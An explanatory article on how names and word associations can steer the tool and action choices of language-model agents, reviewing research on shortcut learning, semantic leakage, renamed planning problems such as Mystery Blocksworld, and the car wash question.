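# Word associations that steer the actions of language-model agents

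## How an agent chooses an action, and when a word is the wrong reason

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. A language-model agent uses such a model to choose actions, which ordinary software carries out. Companies use agents to answer mail, edit code, search databases and manage files. An agent receives nearly all its information as text, which is full of the names of tools, files, places and people. These names are usually helpful. A tool called `delete_file`, for example, almost always deletes a file. But names also carry associations from the model's training, and an agent can choose an action based on these associations when it should rely on the facts of the task. It might pick a tool because its name resembles a word in the request, even though the tool's description shows that it does something else.

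Researchers have studied parts of this problem under names such as shortcut learning, annotation artifacts and semantic leakage. The older work is about programs that label images or sentences. Findings from this research may not apply to agents, since a model that finishes a sentence oddly will not necessarily choose a wrong action.

### One step of an agent

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes tool use as a contract. The developer specifies which operations exist and what inputs each one takes. The model chooses when to call them but never runs anything itself.

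Suppose a user asks an assistant whether it is raining in San Francisco. The developer's program sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools. The model responds with a short structured block containing a tool's name, `get_weather`, and its argument, the city. The program queries a weather service, adds the result to the conversation as text, and sends the whole history back to the model. The model then either requests another tool call or replies to the user. Longer tasks repeat this cycle many times, and the history grows with each call.

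Anthropic's *Define tools* describes three main parts of each tool in that list: a name, a plain-text description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a schema of the parameters it accepts. Together these parts make up the tool metadata. Anthropic's software writes the metadata, but not the tool's code, into the system prompt, the block of instructions that precedes the conversation. If a programmer changed the code of `get_weather` to return stock prices and left the metadata alone, the model's input would be the same until the first result came back.

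Names reach an agent through the user's request, the tool list and the results of tool calls. The tool list contains tool names, parameter names and permitted values (`celsius`, `fahrenheit`), and results can contain file names, customer names or web page titles. Strangers may have written some of these. For example, many agents take tools from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for offering tools to an agent, and the server's author chooses the tools' names and descriptions.

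Names can also matter before the model compares any tools. An agent connected to several services may have hundreds of tools available, and Claude's accuracy in picking the right one falls once the list passes 30 to 50, according to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*. To avoid this, the model can start with a short list and search for other tools. It writes a query such as "weather" and receives, by default, up to five tools whose names, descriptions, or parameter names and descriptions match. Anthropic switches this search on by default in its kit for building agents. In the company's internal tests with large tool libraries, it raised the accuracy of the model Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. But because the search matches text, a suitable tool whose metadata lacks the expected words may never reach the model, so a wrong choice can originate in the search rather than in the model's comparison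 of tools.

### Rules that work until they don't

When a model relies on a name even though better information is next to it, the usual explanation is that it is using a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions.

In one toy example, researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features could be used to sort these pictures correctly: shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), and location. The network learned to use location. An ordinary test would not have revealed this, because developers usually make the test set by splitting one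 collection at random, so the test pictures show the same pattern as the training pictures. When the researchers moved the stars and moons to new places, the network did no better than guessing. Image classifiers that recognise cows by the grass around them fail in the same way when the cow stands on a beach.

Like the grass, tool names usually accompany the right function, so relying on them seldom hurts a model's performance in training. A cue is any word, name, tag or number in the input that may influence a choice. It becomes a shortcut when it only happens to accompany the right answer and the model follows it even when it accompanies a wrong one.

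Language researchers found such cues in natural language inference well before anyone built agents on language models. In this task, a program reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. To build large training sets, researchers showed crowd workers a sentence and asked them to write one new sentence for each of the three labels. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the worker's sentence alone. This should be impossible without the original sentence, but the classifier labelled about 67% of one test set (SNLI) and about 53% of another (MultiNLI) correctly. Always guessing the most common label gives roughly 35%.

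The workers' word choices gave clues to the label. When asked to write a contradiction, many used "nobody", "no" or "never". The word "cat" was also associated with contradiction, probably because so many of the original sentences described photographs of dogs. On the SNLI test, the best of three leading systems scored 93% on the items that the half-blind classifier got right and 73% on the items it got wrong. The systems could do some real inference, but a good part of their success came from items that contained these clues.

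*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested whether language systems follow a suspected rule of answering that one sentence implies another whenever the first contains every word of the second. The rule gives the right answer for "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one if the first sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge". The paper's test set, HANS, contains thousands of sentence pairs on which this rule or two narrower versions of it fail. Four systems that did well on the ordinary test scored below 10% on most of these pairs, where random guessing would score 50%. BERT, then a leading language model, got none right when the sentences differed only in who did what to whom.

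The training data explain much of this failure. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples that supported the word-overlap rule and 261 that contradicted it, and about half of the contradicting ones contained a negation that a model could treat as a special case. Adding 30,000 examples built like the test, roughly 8% of the original training set, largely fixed the failure. But when the researchers left out passive sentences for which "implies" was correct and kept those for which it was wrong, BERT scored 0% on the missing type. It had probably learned another shortcut, that passives never imply anything. Gururangan and colleagues ran into a similar problem. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no" leaves a data set in which "no" predicts the other two labels.

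The systems and data sets are old, and today's models handle sentences like these easily, but the method still applies. A model can score well on familiar material by using either a sound rule or a shortcut. A test can show which one it used only if it includes cases where the cue doesn't lead to the right answer.

### A liking for yellow

Modern chatbots show a looser kind of association when they have no label to predict. Given "He likes yellow. He works as a", OpenAI's GPT-4o continued with "school bus driver". In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) called this semantic leakage, meaning that a word in the prompt affects a part of the output it should have no bearing on. In other outputs, a man who likes koalas eats eucalyptus leaves, someone called Cedar has a friend in a treehouse, and a woman who "got cold feet" before a speech hurts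 her ankle the next day.

Their measure, the Leak-Rate, compares two completions. One completes a control prompt ("His favorite food is"), and the other completes the same prompt with a concept added in front ("He likes koalas. His favorite food is"). A separate program scores how close in meaning each completion is to the concept. The pair scores 1 if the completion of the prompt with the concept is closer, 0 if the control completion is closer, and 0.5 if they tie. The Leak-Rate is the average score over all pairs, expressed as a percentage. If adding the concept had no effect, either completion would be equally likely to be closer to it, so 50% means no leakage.

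Across 109 prompts and 13 models from OpenAI and Meta, the rates ranged from 61% to 86%, depending on the model and on the program that judged closeness. Human judges, who did not know the purpose of the exercise, confirmed the pattern. Models with extra training to follow instructions mostly leaked more than the same models without it.

Chance alone gives a Leak-Rate of 50%, so a rate of 77% does not mean that 77% of the completions leaked. Under the simple assumption that leaking pairs always score 1 and all other pairs are coin flips, a Leak-Rate of L corresponds to a leaking share of 2L − 1, or 54% in this case. The measure also counts some sensible continuations as leakage. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that mentions a green house and a continuation that refers to the "green house" again. One of the four small models Smilga tested had a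 high rate largely because it repeated the prompt. The smallest often had a low rate because it tended to produce the same continuation whatever colour the prompt mentioned.

Leakage may also have a more charitable explanation. When someone asks for a guess about a stranger and mentions only that he likes yellow, the listener can reasonably assume that the yellow is relevant. Perhaps the model is likewise inferring what one person is like from little evidence. In *Guilt by Association* (October 2026), Chen, West and Gonen tested this by giving the trait to somebody else, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". They ran 246 such prompts on nine models, along with versions in which both sentences were about the same person. Every model's leakage stayed above 50% when the trait belonged to somebody else, and four of the nine leaked more than they did in the same-person versions.

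The same thing happened with stereotypes. When someone walked past a shop or saw a poster connected with a stereotypically female concept, the models guessed that the person was female in 34.8% of answers, compared with 14.2% for a neutral scene. Averaged over male and female concepts, these incidental mentions shifted the guesses 73% as much as saying that the person took part in the activity or shopped at the store.

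That result considerably weakens the charitable reading, and it is the finding most relevant to agents, whose inputs contain many words about other people, files and tasks. But it does not show that agents act on such words. Eight of the nine models were small open ones with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the ninth was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and all the prompts were short and in English. Chen and colleagues kept the prompts short because a long text contains too many cues to trace an effect to one of them. A question about a favourite food also has no right answer, so there is little to counteract an association, whereas a tool description provides definite information that can counteract it.

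### A choice that follows the name

A name-driven choice is an action that would change if a name were replaced while every relevant fact stayed the same. "Action" here means what the software does, regardless of the label the model writes to trigger it.

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to clear last year's invoices off a shared drive, but so that the auditors can get them back. The agent has two tools: `archive_files`, described as "Moves files to long-term storage, from which anyone can restore them," and `purge_files`, described as "Deletes files permanently." A second version of the task swaps the two names but keeps each description with its function, so `purge_files` moves files to storage and `archive_files` deletes them. This is a paired test, in which two versions of one task differ in a single feature, and it has four possible outcomes.

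| With the true names, the agent | With the names swapped, the agent | The choice is consistent with |
|---|---|---|
| stores the invoices | stores the invoices | following the function |
| stores the invoices | deletes the invoices | following the name `archive_files` |
| deletes the invoices | stores the invoices | following the name `purge_files` |
| deletes the invoices | deletes the invoices | misreading the request or the descriptions |

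The agent in the top row writes a different tool name in each version but does the same thing both times, which is what the user wanted. The agent in the second row makes no visible mistake until the names are swapped. Names also drive the choice in the third row, where "clear" in the request may have pulled the agent towards "purge". The agent in the bottom row makes a bad mistake that the names did not cause, so better names would not fix it.

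The swapped version sets two cues against each other. Image recognition researchers have long used the same method, as Geirhos and colleagues describe. Standard networks of the time classified a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant as an elephant, which showed that they relied on texture.

One run of each version proves little, because a model's output varies from run to run. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, who trained agents that came to search the web more often when a certain tag appeared, therefore compare rates. They take the share of runs in which the agent calls a tool when the cue is present and subtract the share when it is absent:

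Δ = rate(tool, with cue) − rate(tool, without cue)

They define a tool choice as spurious when the cue raises the probability of the tool well above what the task alone would warrant and the tool brings no advantage on that task. The second condition covers calls that do no visible harm. An agent can run a pointless web search, ignore the result and still answer correctly, so a score based on final answers wouldn't reveal the unnecessary search.

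Name-driven choices are a broader category because they include choices that turn out well. The agent in the second row of the table relied on the name in both versions and was right in one of them. Comparing overall deletion rates can miss these choices. If an agent follows `archive_files` in some tasks and `purge_files` in equally many others, its overall deletion rate is the same under both sets of names. Comparing the two versions of each task avoids this problem.

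### What a changed name can and cannot prove

A model can still reasonably use a tool's name as evidence. It never receives the code, so names and descriptions are its main evidence about what a tool does, and developers are right to choose them well. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* reports that replacing arbitrary strings of letters and digits with readable names made Claude significantly more precise at retrieving information. Plain numbering from zero also helped, so part of the gain may come from labels being easier to copy rather than from their meaning. A name is informative when it goes with the function and nothing more direct contradicts it, but it misleads when the description, an earlier result or the user's own words point the other way, and relying on it then is an error. Some names are irrelevant, like Henry's koalas. Gururangan and colleagues made a similar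 point about their cue words. The word "animal" gives away the label, but a dog really is an animal, and a model that never saw such examples would miss something true.

A drop in performance after a change of names is also ambiguous, because the agent may have lost a helpful name or been misled by a wrong one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent handles the invoices correctly in 96 runs out of 100 with the true names, in 91 with the labels `tool_a` and `tool_b`, and in 60 with the names swapped. Removing the helpful names lowered the count by 5, and using wrong names lowered it by another 31. Someone who tested only the true and swapped names would see a fall of 36 without knowing how much came from each cause, while someone who compared the true names only with the neutral labels would see a fall of 5 and might conclude that names hardly matter. Similarly, when researchers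 replace the names of actions in planning problems with meaningless strings, a lower score may reflect only the loss of helpful names, with no wrong association involved. Swapping names also makes a tool's name contradict its description. A careful agent might stop and ask about a tool called `archive_files` that is described as deleting files permanently, and a scorer should not count that as following the name.

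Finally, an agent's choice may change for reasons unrelated to a word's meaning. Anthropic found that putting the service first or last in a tool name, as in `asana_search` or `search_asana`, had "non-trivial effects" on its tool-use tests, even though both names contain the same two words. The effects differed between models. A tool's position in the list is an even more likely source of confusion. If the storage tool always comes first and the experimenter swaps only the names, an agent that always picks the first tool will store the invoices in both versions and appear to choose by function. If the experimenter swaps the descriptions instead, the same agent will appear to choose by name.

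Live systems do not shuffle the list of tools to cancel out an agent's preference for a position. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that servers return their tools in the same order each time, because a stable list is easier to cache. A preference for a position can therefore look like a steady preference for a name. An experimenter can separate the two by running every version again with the order of the tools reversed.

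## Planning problems with the action names replaced

Planning problems allow a cleaner renaming test than a storage tool with a doubtful name. A planning problem gives a starting situation, a goal and a list of permitted actions, and its solution is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. The problem states what each action requires and changes, so an experimenter can replace every name without changing any fact needed to solve it. A program called a plan validator then simulates the plan step by step and checks whether each step obeys the rules and whether the plan reaches the goal.

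### Three blocks on a table

Blocksworld is a toy problem with a long history in planning research. It has a table, some blocks and a hand that can hold one block at a time. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it. It can only take a block that has nothing on top.

*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2024) gives an example with three blocks. The yellow block sits on the red one, the orange block stands alone, and the goal is to have red on yellow. The hand has to free the red block first, so it unstacks yellow and puts it down. It then picks up red and stacks it on yellow.

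Researchers usually write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. One file defines the actions, and another lists the objects, the starting situation and the goal. Picking up a block looks like this:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?b)
  :precondition (and (clear ?b) (ontable ?b) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?b) (not (clear ?b))
               (not (ontable ?b)) (not (handempty))))
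```

The precondition lists what must be true beforehand: nothing is on the block, the block is on the table, and the hand is empty. The effect is that the hand holds the block and those three facts are no longer true.

Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem in other words. A clear block becomes a "province", a block on the table a "planet", and an empty hand "harmony". Holding a block becomes "pain", and a block that sits on another one "craves" it. The action `pick-up` becomes `attack`:

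```
(:action attack
  :parameters (?b)
  :precondition (and (province ?b) (planet ?b) (harmony))
  :effect (and (pain ?b) (not (province ?b))
               (not (planet ?b)) (not (harmony))))
```

In the Mystery version of the three-block problem, the yellow block is object b and the red block is object a. At the start, b craves a, and the goal is for a to crave b. The solution has the same four steps.

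| Step | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Situation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack yellow from red | feast b from a | the hand holds yellow, and red is clear |
| 2 | put down yellow | succumb b | yellow is on the table, and the hand is empty |
| 3 | pick up red | attack a | the hand holds red |
| 4 | stack red on yellow | overcome a from b | red is on yellow |

Replacing nine words, four for actions and five for facts, turns one version into the other, except for the labels of the blocks. Conventional planning programs treat the two versions as essentially identical. Drew McDermott introduced disguised problems of this kind into the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs did not depend on knowledge of a particular domain.

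### GPT-4 in 2023

A group led from Arizona State University began testing language models on planning problems with the action names replaced. It also released PlanBench, a collection of planning problems with templates that turn the formal descriptions into plain English. PlanBench became the usual test of whether language models can plan.

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks each. They replaced the normal names with either "deceptive" ones, the Mystery vocabulary of attacking and feasting, or random strings such as `1jpkithdyjmlikck`. A program translated each answer into PDDL, and the plan validator VAL checked it. With a plain-English description and one solved example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 206 problems with the normal names, 26 with the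 deceptive names and 12 with the random strings. Other prompts gave similar results.

| Prompt | Normal names | Deceptive names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English, one example | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| Plain English, no example | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| Plain English, one example with each step justified | 214 | 54 | – |
| PDDL, one example | 75 | 17 | – |
| PDDL, no example | 106 | 3 | – |

In plain English with the normal action names, GPT-4 did as well without an example as with one. With the names replaced, it solved almost no problems unless it was given an example. It had apparently been getting the same kind of guidance from words like "stack" and "pick up" as it would from an example.

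Outside help did little for the disguised problems. In one experiment, GPT-4 received feedback from VAL on which step of a failed plan broke which rule, then tried again, up to 15 times. It solved 41 of 50 previously failed problems with normal names, but only 5 of 50 with deceptive ones. In another experiment, a conventional planner repaired GPT-4's plans. It needed an average of 8.9 search steps with normal names and 16.1 with deceptive ones, compared with 15.8 when it started from nothing.

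Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that these models' planning successes probably came from pattern matching, because real reasoning should still work when the names change. That was a fair conclusion about GPT-4, though the standard is strict. They also gave ordinary Blocksworld problems to 50 people, 39 of whom produced a valid plan, but they didn't test these people on the version with the names replaced. People would probably find it harder to work out how to make one object crave another, but that wouldn't mean they cannot reason.

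### Why deceptive names did no worse than random ones

GPT-4 solved 26 problems when the actions had deceptive names, such as "attack" and "feast", and 12 when the names were random strings. Random strings have no misleading associations, so if the deceptive names had been steering GPT-4 into wrong actions, it should have solved more problems with the random ones. The older models in the same study showed no consistent pattern. One solved 14 problems with deceptive names and 5 with random ones, while another solved 4 and 5. These scores therefore give no evidence that misleading names did any harm beyond the loss of helpful ones.

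The results don't rule out harm from the deceptive words, either. GPT-4 failed more than 95% of the problems under each disguise, which leaves little room for one to look worse than the other. Random strings are also difficult in their own way, because the model has to reproduce 16 meaningless characters correctly in every step, and this could hide some harm from the deceptive words. The deceptive words also aren't very misleading. "Attack" is an odd name for picking up a block, but it doesn't suggest putting one down.

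GPT-4's individual answers are more informative than the totals. Valmeekam and colleagues print several of its answers to one four-block problem, in which a sits on b, d sits on c, and the goal is to have c on a. The correct plan removes d from c and then moves c. Given the problem in PDDL with normal names, GPT-4 took a off b, put it down and then tried to pick up c, although d was still on top of it. Given the Mystery version in PDDL, it produced the same wrong plan in the other vocabulary. Both plans had the same structure as the solved example in the prompt, where the second block was free to move. Because GPT-4 made the same mistake with normal names, its error on the Mystery version is not evidence that the strange names caused it.

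Two of its plain-English answers to the Mystery version look different. The goal was that c craves a, and both plans ended with "feast c from a". Under the stated rules, feasting removes a craving and "overcome" creates one, but in ordinary English craving and feasting belong together. An error caused by a word association would look like this, and it resembles the semantic leakage that Gonen and colleagues measured in free text. But two answers are weak evidence, and two others with the same goal ended correctly with "overcome". Settling the matter would require counting such endings across all the failed plans and comparing the result with the count for the equivalent ending in the random version.

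### A trained planner that kept the old words

GPT-4 had no special training for these problems. Huang and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2-7B, on 4,000 solved problems from each of eight planning domains, including Blocksworld, all described in plain English. On new Blocksworld problems of similar length, 98.5% of its plans were valid. On Mystery Blocksworld, none of its plans were valid, and none consisted entirely of steps that the rules permitted.

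The planner mostly wrote the original Blocksworld actions instead of the renamed ones, even when the researchers supplied the first Mystery step as a hint. Some of its steps referred to an "object 1" that appeared in neither version of the problem. The researchers also tried shuffling the order of the rules in the training problems, training the model to write out its reasoning or correct its own mistakes, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good plans. None of these methods raised the score on the disguised problems above zero.

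Unfamiliar words alone do not explain this. The researchers also tested the planner on two domains missing from its training, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and a storage problem. The version trained on shuffled rules reached the goal in neither, but 75.5% of its plans there used the new actions in a permitted way, so it could use new actions when the whole problem was new. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the sentence patterns of a problem the planner had seen thousands of times, and these patterns may have cued the old answer. Huang and colleagues offer a similar "optimistic" interpretation, in which the model connects the disguised problem with the original and then reverts to the original's words.

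These actions were wrong because the planner wrote names from its training instead of the names it was given. An agent that made the same mistake would call a tool that does not exist. The ordinary meanings of "attack" and "feast" did not cause the errors, since the planner barely used those words.

### Larger problems and newer models

By 2025 the strongest models were solving far larger problems than PlanBench's, with or without meaningful names. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. They used new tasks, which reduce the risk that a model has seen the answers in training. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most 5 blocks and need at most 16 steps, whereas the new set has up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps.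 Other domains involve pushing boxes around a grid (Sokoban), delivering packages (Transport) and making sandwiches for children with allergies (Childsnack).

Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes, but could not run any software. The researchers checked every plan with VAL and counted a task as solved if the plan was valid, regardless of length. For the disguised version, they replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects with random strings. They also ran three conventional planners, the best of which was Scorpion Maidu, a winner at the 2023 competition.

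| Solver | Solved with normal names | Solved with random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −5.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −12.9% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −25.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −40.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any of the conventional planners when the actions had normal names. It solved 231 with random strings, within three of the best planner. Solving that many large problems without meaningful names takes more than matching familiar words, so this overturns the broad conclusion people drew from the 2023 results. But every model that solved any tasks did worse with random strings, and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 53 fewer.

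The loss also varied widely between domains. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, fell from 19 solved tasks to 3 in Blocksworld but only from 38 to 34 in Spanner. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 lost tasks in all eight domains, so chance is an unlikely explanation for their drops. But after the renaming, Gemini 3 Pro rose from 35 to 39 in Blocksworld, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 30 to 34 in Transport. Random strings can hardly have made these tasks easier, so at least some of the movement is probably run-to-run variation. Across all domains, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed at least 18 tasks it had solved before and solved at least 4 it had failed, for a net loss of 14.

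Newer models do not always depend less on names. Gemini 3 Pro lost a slightly larger share than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the share halved only with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google has since released newer models, and this short series is a weak basis for predicting how much they would lose if the names were changed.

#### More reasoning for the same answer

Gemini 3.1 Pro's small drop in performance understates how much the original names had helped it. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Corrêa and colleagues counted the tokens it used, which are the short pieces of text that models read and write. It used substantially more tokens on the disguised tasks, and on some it reached the limit of 65,536. With a lower limit, it might have solved fewer of the disguised tasks. A run that runs out of tokens also counts as a failure, even though no word has misled the model.

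An agent can reach the same final action under two sets of action names but use very different amounts of reasoning to get there. If its reasoning is tightly limited, it may fail with one set and succeed with the other, even though it works through both versions in the same way.

#### Recognising a problem without its names

Random strings do not hide the structure of the rules, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning also showed that it often identified the domain from that structure alone. For instance, it recognized a grid with objects to push as Sokoban. It consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

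Once the model has recognised Sokoban, it can draw on what it learned about the game in training, so the disguised version is not a pure test of reasoning from the stated rules. But recognition doesn't seem to explain the high score. In the four domains that the model never recognised, it solved 141 tasks with normal names and 134 with random strings. In the four that it recognised, it solved 104 and 97. It lost seven tasks in each group, so the share lost was, if anything, slightly larger in the domains it recognised.

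Huang's small planner may also have recognised Blocksworld despite the replaced words, but it answered in the original vocabulary and failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro could use what it recognised and still write its plan in the random strings that the task required.

### Replacing the names a few at a time

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, took 40 Blocksworld problems and replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the action and fact names with meaningless ones. This gives five points of comparison, whereas replacing all the names at once gives only two. They gave every version to Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, and checked its plans by simulation. A simple search program had been able to solve each problem within a fixed limit, so the shortest solution was known, and it stayed the same in every version.

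| Share of names replaced | Problems solved, out of 40 | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 | 67.5% | 52.0–79.9% |
| 25% | 25 | 62.5% | 47.0–75.8% |
| 50% | 19 | 47.5% | 32.9–62.5% |
| 75% | 15 | 37.5% | 24.2–53.0% |
| 100% | 16 | 40.0% | 26.3–55.4% |

The model attempted a plan every time, so refusals did not cause the drop. More of its plans contained actions that were badly formed or that the rules did not permit at that point. An action also counted as wrong if its name was not in the renamed vocabulary, so a model that went back to writing `pick-up` would fail just as Huang's planner did.

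Replacing the names gradually could in principle show how they help. If a model only needs to recognise Blocksworld, a few remaining names might be enough, and the score would stay high until nearly all of them were replaced. If each name helps the model understand its own action, the score should fall steadily. The results look more like a steady fall, but 40 problems are too few to decide. Even the intervals for no replacement and full replacement overlap slightly. Because every version uses the same 40 problems, counting how many changed from solved to unsolved, and how many changed the other way, would be more informative than comparing separate intervals.

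Another result from the same study is a reason for more caution. The drop disappeared on separately drawn problems, again 40 of each kind. Qwen 2.5-72B solved 30% with normal names and 35% in a Mystery version with meaningless names. The two sets contained different problems, so one may have been harder, and the comparison is weaker than the gradual test. Even so, the model's success rate with normal names differed by more than 37 percentage points between this sample and the one in the gradual test, which is more than the whole effect of the renaming. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, fell from 40% to zero on the separately drawn problems. Debnath and colleagues say they cannot explain the larger model's pattern.

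They attribute the 27.5-point drop in the gradual test entirely to how easily the model can interpret the vocabulary. The design rules out a change in the difficulty of the problems, but it cannot separate the effect of lost meaning from difficulty reading and copying strange strings. Badly formed actions are what copying errors would produce.

### A game in which the names made no difference

In all these experiments the normal names are accurate, since `pick-up` does pick up a block. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) built a task in which meaningful names carry no useful information. In their text game, *Hero's Journey*, an agent must defeat a guardian. The agent reads accounts of earlier heroes and has to work out the hidden rule that links a guardian's traits to the weapon or extra steps needed to beat it. It must then go to the shop, buy the weapon, travel to the guardian and fight.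 The researchers made up the rules without regard to real-world associations, so a large guardian may require a small weapon.

Each game came in one of two vocabularies. One had names like "obsidian blade" and "dragon-blooded", and the other had nonsense such as `vrel_Z` and `krev_A`. The score multiplies the share of games won by a measure of efficiency:

efficiency = (n / t − 1) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of attempts needed to try every option, and t is the attempt on which the agent succeeded. With five options, an agent scores 1 if it succeeds on the first attempt, 0.375 on the second, and 0 on the last, so it gets no credit for succeeding only by trying every option.

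The average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini differed by only 0.001 between the two vocabularies. Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, did about as well with both when the hidden rule concerned extra steps, but scored 0.126 higher with the nonsense names when the rule concerned the choice of weapon. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the meaningful names may have misled it, since their obvious associations did not help identify the rule.

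The null result for GPT-5.4 mini is consistent with the drops in the planning studies. The researchers renamed traits, characters, weapons and places but kept verbs such as "buy" and "defeat", so it was always clear what the agent's actions did. The meaningful names added no useful information, so removing them did no harm. Presumably any misleading associations they carried also had little effect on GPT-5.4 mini, at least on average. However, it scored quite low on most of the games about extra steps, so a small effect there would be hard to detect.

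Qwen3.5-27B did worse with meaningful names than with meaningless ones. This is the opposite of the planning results, which makes it more interesting for the question of harm. It would be expected if words were steering some of the model's choices, but it is a single result from one model, and the average does not show which weapons the model wrongly bought.

### What a drop after renaming can prove

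GPT-5 solved 53 fewer tasks when the names were replaced, which shows that some of its successes depended on them. Relying on the names helped in those cases because they were accurate. Corrêa and colleagues also conclude that the names provide useful context.

Such a loss may only mean that the model no longer has the help that meaningful names gave it, as with the neutrally labelled invoice tools, so it is not evidence that names cause wrong actions. Evidence of harm would be a model failing with the meaningful names and succeeding with neutral ones. Qwen3.5-27B's scores in *Hero's Journey* fit this pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro's four extra Transport tasks also fit it, but Transport's normal names are accurate, and chance is the more likely explanation.

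The size of a drop also doesn't show how dangerous a misleading name would be, because random strings have no ordinary meaning that could conflict with the stated rules. DeepSeek-R1, which lost 41% of its solved tasks, might depend heavily on names and still follow the rules when the two conflict. A model with a small drop might follow a wrong name on the few occasions when it meets one.

A sharper version of the three-block problem would swap the names `pick-up` and `put-down` and leave all the rules in place. The correct plan would then read: unstack yellow from red, "pick up" yellow, "put down" red, stack red on yellow. A model that follows the ordinary meanings of the names would write the usual plan, and the validator would reject its second step, because the action now called `put-down` requires an empty hand and the hand is holding the yellow block. The rejected plan would still be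 valid under the ordinary meanings. A copying error or a miscounted block would rarely produce such a plan, so an experimenter who checked each failed plan against both sets of meanings could tell how many of the failures came from the names.

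## The car wash question: a short distance that prompts the answer "walk"

A planning problem in PDDL states every condition that matters to its solution. Everyday requests leave most conditions out, and the model has to supply them. In February 2026 a Mastodon user posted a question whose answer depends on one such condition. He wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and he asked whether to walk or drive. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026), he tried the question on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four told him to walk.

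He should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash to be cleaned. The models' advice to walk matches a typical shortcut, "short distance, so walk", which works for almost any errand over such a distance but not for one that is about the car itself.

The choice here is driven by a distance rather than a name, and changing the distance would change the facts. The models also only gave advice, which no software carried out, and an agent that went to the car wash on foot might notice its mistake on arrival. But the question has led to detailed experiments on how a familiar cue can outweigh an unstated condition, and agents face many such conditions.

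### One run and ten runs

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to the models through Opper, a company that connects customers to many developers' models. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single run, 11 chose "drive", the correct answer. In ten further runs, only five models chose it every time, and 33 never did. OpenAI's GPT-5 chose it in seven of the ten.

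A single "drive" answer is weak evidence of how a model reasoned. On its first run, Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive" for a reason unrelated to where the car was. It argued that walking burns calories, and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. In the next ten runs it made the same argument but chose "walk" every time.

The survey company Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same choice, and 71.5% chose "drive". Some of the others may have answered carelessly or assumed that the car was already at the car wash. People are not a perfect standard on this question, and GPT-5 did about as well as they did.

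### How distance competes with purpose

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly a model leans towards each answer. They used seven open-weight models, whose output probabilities anyone can read directly. After the question they added the word "Final:" and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score favours walking. A score of 2.4, for example, means that the model rates "walk" about 11 times as likely as "drive".

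The researchers calculated this score for trips to the car wash and to a coffee shop, at 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres. For the coffee shop, the answer should depend on the distance, so the score should start above zero and drop below it as the trip gets longer. For the car wash, the score should be below zero at every distance. A model that ignored the purpose of the trip would produce the same curve for both.

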